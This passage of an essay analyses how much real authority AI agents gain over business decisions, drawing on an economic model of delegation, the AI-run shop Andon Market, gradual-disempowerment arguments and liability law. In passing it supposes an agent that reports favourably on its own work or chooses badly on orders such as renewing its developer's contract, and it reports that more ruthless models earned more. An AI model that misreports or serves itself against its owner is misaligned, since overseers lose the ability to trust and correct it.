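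Suppose B is 100 and checking costs 50E². The marginal cost is then 100E, and the best choice of E is 1 − ae. The subordinate's real authority, the probability that their proposal settles the matter, is (1 − E)e.

| Subordinate | a | e | Supervisor informed (E) | Subordinate's real authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Excellent | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

Checking the mediocre subordinate raises the supervisor's payoff from 20 to 52. Checking the excellent one raises it only from 90.3 to 90.7, which is barely worth the effort, so a supervisor who mostly stops checking may be acting sensibly. The supervisor has full formal authority in both rows, but in the second the subordinate makes most of the decisions.

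A heavier workload has a similar effect. If checking the mediocre subordinate took twice as much work, E would fall to 0.4 and the subordinate's real authority would triple to 0.24. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that give subordinates more control, and an owner with 400 orders a month may face both.

These examples hold e fixed. In the full model, subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect their boss to interfere less, which is a reason to leave human staff some freedom. That reason is probably weaker for an AI agent, because its thoroughness depends mostly on its training and on how much computing power it can use.

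An uninformed supervisor can sometimes still influence the decision. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the projects would lose money and the subordinate has evidence the supervisor can verify, the supervisor can refuse to approve anything until that evidence rules out the bad project. The example company's owner could do this by rejecting any contract longer than a year unless it came with a competing supplier's quote. The owner wouldn't need to understand cloud computing, but the quote would have to come directly from the other supplier.

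### Trusting an AI agent too much

So far the supervisor has known the true value of a. Suppose instead that the owner of the example company believes a is 0.95 when it is really 0.5, and that e is 0.95. The owner checks as rarely as they would with the excellent subordinate, so the AI agent's real authority is still 0.86. The owner expects a payoff of about 91 but gets only 52. An owner who knew the true value of a would raise E to about 0.53 and get 61.

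In the simplest version of the model, a is the probability that both sides prefer the same project. The owner would then expect to approve a project they wouldn't have chosen in about 4% of decisions, but would actually do so in 43%.

How long the mistake lasts depends on how the owner checks the orders. An owner who properly examined a random tenth of them would look at about 40 a month and disagree with nearly half, so within a month they would stop believing that a was 0.95.

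The mistake could last much longer if the owner checked the AI agent's work only by reading the agent's own summaries. It could also last if the agent chose well on routine orders but badly on a rare kind of order, such as whether to renew the company's contract with the agent's developer. Random checks would mostly turn up routine orders, so the owner's trust would grow. The developer might also update the model, which would make a year of good results weaker evidence about the next month.

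### A shop run by an AI agent

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, internet access, a corporate credit card and instructions to make a profit.

The legal powers stayed with humans and their companies. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). That comes to $270,000, so humans had made by far the largest commitment before Luna bought anything. Andon Labs owns the shop through a subsidiary and formally employs the staff. The bank account presumably belongs to one of these companies too, since a bank couldn't have accepted Luna as a customer.

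Luna makes most of the daily decisions. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) lists banking, bookkeeping, purchasing, pricing and staff schedules among its tasks. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, describes ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards without prior human approval, and referring a broken checkout tool to "the Board". An AI agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, and Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases. However, Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, has described Luna as having full autonomy apart from the lease.

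Humans stepped in mainly over legal matters. The company obtained the permits and arranges staff pay when Luna cancels a shift, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. The company also intervened several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law, etailment reports. A separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule.

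The best-known intervention concerned the dismissal of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was a good fit. *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* (MENA Startup Digest) reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) notes that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Humans therefore held the formal authority, and their prompting makes it doubtful that Luna had much real authority either.

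*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a dispute over the company card. The employee asked to buy snacks with it, and Luna approved the purchase but then reversed the decision. The employee bought them anyway. Here, the person holding the card had more control over the payment than the AI manager did.

Humans were much less active when the decisions were only bad for business. After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget was left, and the shop had taken in about $20,000. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Petersson said Andon Labs would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, which doesn't include overpricing a book.

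Other owners may be less relaxed than Andon Labs, which wants to learn what an AI agent does when people leave it alone and so has a reason to let Luna lose money. Andon Labs also doesn't depend on the shop's profits, and could close the shop quickly at little cost beyond the rent. The owner of the example company would mind the losses much more, but would also find it much harder to close the business.

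Paid engineers supervise Andon Market. Andon Labs' other founder, Axel Backlund, said in an interview that humans always oversee high-risk decisions, according to World Journal's *AI管理商店 最後人類員工也被炒了*. But Andon Labs doesn't expect this arrangement to last. Petersson describes its businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026), and the company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage".

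### Competition and the cost of review

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system seizing it. Companies now mostly have to produce what people want, because people do the work and spend their wages on what companies sell. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. If AI systems do most of the work, workers will receive and spend much less of the money.

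AI systems may also take over decisions about how companies spend, such as which suppliers to use and what to invest in. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms this way, because firms that insist on strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage. Owners could keep their signing authority and bank mandates throughout. Competition gives firms much less reason to drop human signatures than to drop careful human review, because a signature takes a moment and the law often requires one.

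They describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people remain wealthy through shares or state payments but direct a shrinking part of economic activity, though growth might be excellent. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

The pressure to drop review depends heavily on how good the AI agent is. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each of the example company's orders costs $6,000 a month. If 1% of the orders are worthless, they waste $20,000 a month, and a reviewer who catches a third of them saves more than the review costs. If only one order in 1,000 is worthless, the expected waste is $2,000 a month, and even a reviewer who catches every worthless order costs the company $4,000 a month more than they save.

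That $4,000 is only 0.2% of what the company spends, so a competitor wouldn't win just by saving a reviewer's wages. Delay could matter more. If computing prices change by the hour, a company that holds its orders overnight for a human to review will often pay more than one that doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), instead expect business incentives to favor human control. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be commercially attractive, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems. The figures above support their view for an AI agent that wastes one order in 100, but support Kulveit and colleagues' view for one that wastes one in 1,000. If AI agents keep getting more reliable, Kulveit and colleagues will be right about more of them.

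If nearly all the orders are good, the owner of a single company may lose very little by not reading them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when many companies do the same. A reviewer at the example company checks whether the company needs the computing, but nobody there is paid to check whether AI-run companies as a group are buying too much of the country's electricity. In the economists' model, that harm isn't part of any supervisor's B, so even perfectly diligent supervisors would ignore it.

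An AI agent that serves its owner well may treat other people badly. etailment reports that more ruthless models made more profit in Andon Labs' tests. An owner who compared monthly accounts might choose one of those models without reading any of its decisions.

Governments deal with harms like these through taxes and regulation, and could do so here. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and that AI-run companies could use their wealth to influence policy. This step is more speculative than the argument about firms, because it requires several institutions to weaken together. The paper is also a forecast, and AI agents spend too little today to provide a good test of it.

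### The power to stop

The humans in these stories still keep a great deal of power. The owner of the example company could end the AI agent's spending within about a day without understanding any of its orders, and the agent can't sue to get its mandate back. A landlord can refuse to renew a lease, and a court can freeze an account. These powers don't lapse when unused, so somebody can still act in an emergency after years of inattention.

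A power can also have an effect when nobody uses it. A human manager behaves better because the board might dismiss them. It is less clear that an AI agent would respond usefully to the prospect of being replaced, but the company that sells it would. If owners can easily switch to a competing product, the company has a strong reason to make an agent whose purchases they like. This gives owners some influence over how AI agents spend, even if they leave the spending to AI.

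The main objection is that reversing a decision is expensive. Aghion and Tirole discuss a supervisor who lets decisions go ahead, reviews them afterwards, and reverses only those that do more damage than the reversal would. If cancelling a computing contract costs $2,000, a sensible owner will accept any mistake that costs less.

Stopping the AI agent altogether costs far more. If the example company earns its owner $50,000 a month, and finding people or another AI system to run it would take three months, stopping would cost $150,000. If the owner comes to think there is a 10% chance that the agent will do something that loses $1 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so an owner who cares only about money will keep the agent running. The cost of stopping is also likely to rise over time, as employees who once did the work leave and nobody remembers how to deal with the suppliers.

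OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. The company depended on its employees, and more than 700 of about 770 then threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. An AI agent has no loyal colleagues to threaten a walkout. But a company that relies on one agent for all its work may have nobody else who can do that work, and its owner might reverse a decision to remove the agent just as quickly.

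People with the authority to stop a system also have to notice in time that something is wrong. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Knight's staff wanted to stop the orders and had the authority to do so. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody had acted on them. When staff first tried to fix the problem, they made it worse.

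Owners can make their legal power less disruptive to use. A bank could let the example company's owner cut the monthly limit or block new suppliers without stopping everything. The owner could also keep a second provider ready and practise running the company without the AI agent for a day. Each of these measures takes money or effort even when nothing goes wrong, so an owner under competitive pressure will be tempted to skip them.

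Banks, courts and stablecoin issuers don't depend on the example company's income, so they would lose little by stopping its spending. But they usually have no grounds to block lawful purchases.

### Shareholders and boards

In large companies, it is normal for people to hold formal power over decisions they pay little attention to. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders have limited control over the board, that senior executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. They also observe that directors who don't see the annual report until it is finished usually have to approve it.

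Part of the reason is that a small shareholder pays the full cost of investigating but gets only a small part of the benefit. In the earlier example with the mediocre subordinate, a sole owner would choose an E of 0.8, while a shareholder with 2% of the company and the same cost of checking would choose 0.016.

Shareholders can still use their power. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund, won three seats on the board of the oil company ExxonMobil while owning about 0.02% of it. The fund did the research and ran the campaign, and the largest index funds then voted for some of its candidates. Most of Exxon's owners hadn't investigated the company themselves, but they were able to act once the hedge fund had done so.

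The owner of the example company has an advantage over those shareholders, because a sole owner needs no allies to step in and keeps the whole benefit of doing so. But a listed company has auditors, analysts and rivals looking for an opportunity, whereas no outsider studies the example company in the hope of persuading its owner to act.

Shareholders also leave decisions to directors, and the law holds the directors responsible for them. Courts have sometimes been severe with directors who neglected this responsibility. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered the case of Lillian Pritchard, a director of a reinsurance broker whose sons had taken clients' money out of the business. Pritchard had visited the office once and never read the annual accounts. The court held that directors must keep themselves informed, and found her estate liable for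 more than $10 million.

This is about as close as the law comes to punishing somebody for not looking. But the people who recovered money were creditors whose funds the company should have protected. If the example company pays its suppliers, the only money being wasted is the owner's, so nobody outside the company has a similar claim.

### Would personal liability make people look?

Making somebody personally responsible should raise the gain from checking, and the model gives a rough estimate of how much. This example again uses the excellent subordinate, where E is about 0.10, and treats a as the probability that both sides prefer the same project. If a regulator fines the supervisor 1,000, ten times the value of the best project, for every approved proposal that turns out to be one the supervisor wouldn't have chosen, E rises to 0.57. If the regulator discovers only one such case in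 ten, E rises to just 0.15.

In experiments, too, people who expected to have to justify their accuracy made fewer mistakes with automated aids. Real liability rules are less clear-cut, because prosecutors and regulators have to prove what somebody knew or should have done.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a chief executive or finance chief who wilfully certifies a false financial report faces up to 20 years in prison. The first chief executive tried under this law was Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A civil court later ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion. But a criminal law that applies only to executives who know a report is false gives them less reason to look for problems.

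Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, liability depends less on what a manager knew. Financial firms must record which senior manager is responsible for each main area of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager, provided they can show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 regulators fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without doing enough to check the basis for that assurance. An owner who relies on an AI agent's summary of its own orders does much the same. The case suggests that regulators can penalise a careless approval even when the approver was honest,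 although they took five years and acted only after a very public failure.

Reasonable steps are harder to define when an AI agent makes the decisions. In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, opened a review led by Sheldon Mills into the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services. The Mills Review's subjects include whether existing accountability rules, such as the senior managers regime, will still work as AI systems become more autonomous. The same month, a committee of MPs urged the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 who should be accountable for harm AI causes to customers.

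A useful answer would say how much examination counts as reasonable. The regime could change what happens to individual payments if it requires managers to test whether their reviewers catch bad orders. If managers only have to approve a policy and receive a monthly report, it will produce only paperwork. Even the stricter version would apply only to financial firms, and the example company isn't one.

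Liability can also fall on somebody who had little chance of preventing the harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash. Elish's cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts put much of the blame on human operators, although automated systems had limited what they could see and do.

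In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The driver was partly to blame, but people are bad at the job the driver had, watching a machine that rarely needs help.

A company could create a similar job in its finance department by making one employee responsible for everything its AI agent buys and giving that person 30 seconds per order. In the model, punishing the employee would achieve little. If checking cost ten times as much as before, even a guaranteed fine of 1,000 would raise E only to about 0.06. The employee would still approve most orders without checking them, and the company could dismiss that person when something went wrong. To improve the decisions, liability has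 to extend to whoever sets the employee's time and budget for reviewing orders.

At the example company, that person is the owner. The law on an owner's responsibility for an AI agent's wrongs is unsettled. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder whose AI agents do market research, build a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors without supervision. The agents might break a website's terms, infringe a patent or mislead the investors, and Kolt notes that holding the founder vicariously liable would be difficult. Lawmakers could make that liability clearer, as Delaware's draft does for owners who should have known that their company was acting outside its stated purpose.

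Clearer liability would give the owner a reason to look for orders that might hurt other people, but no new reason to look at an ordinary $5,000 order for computing, because the owner already bears the whole loss if that order is a mistake.
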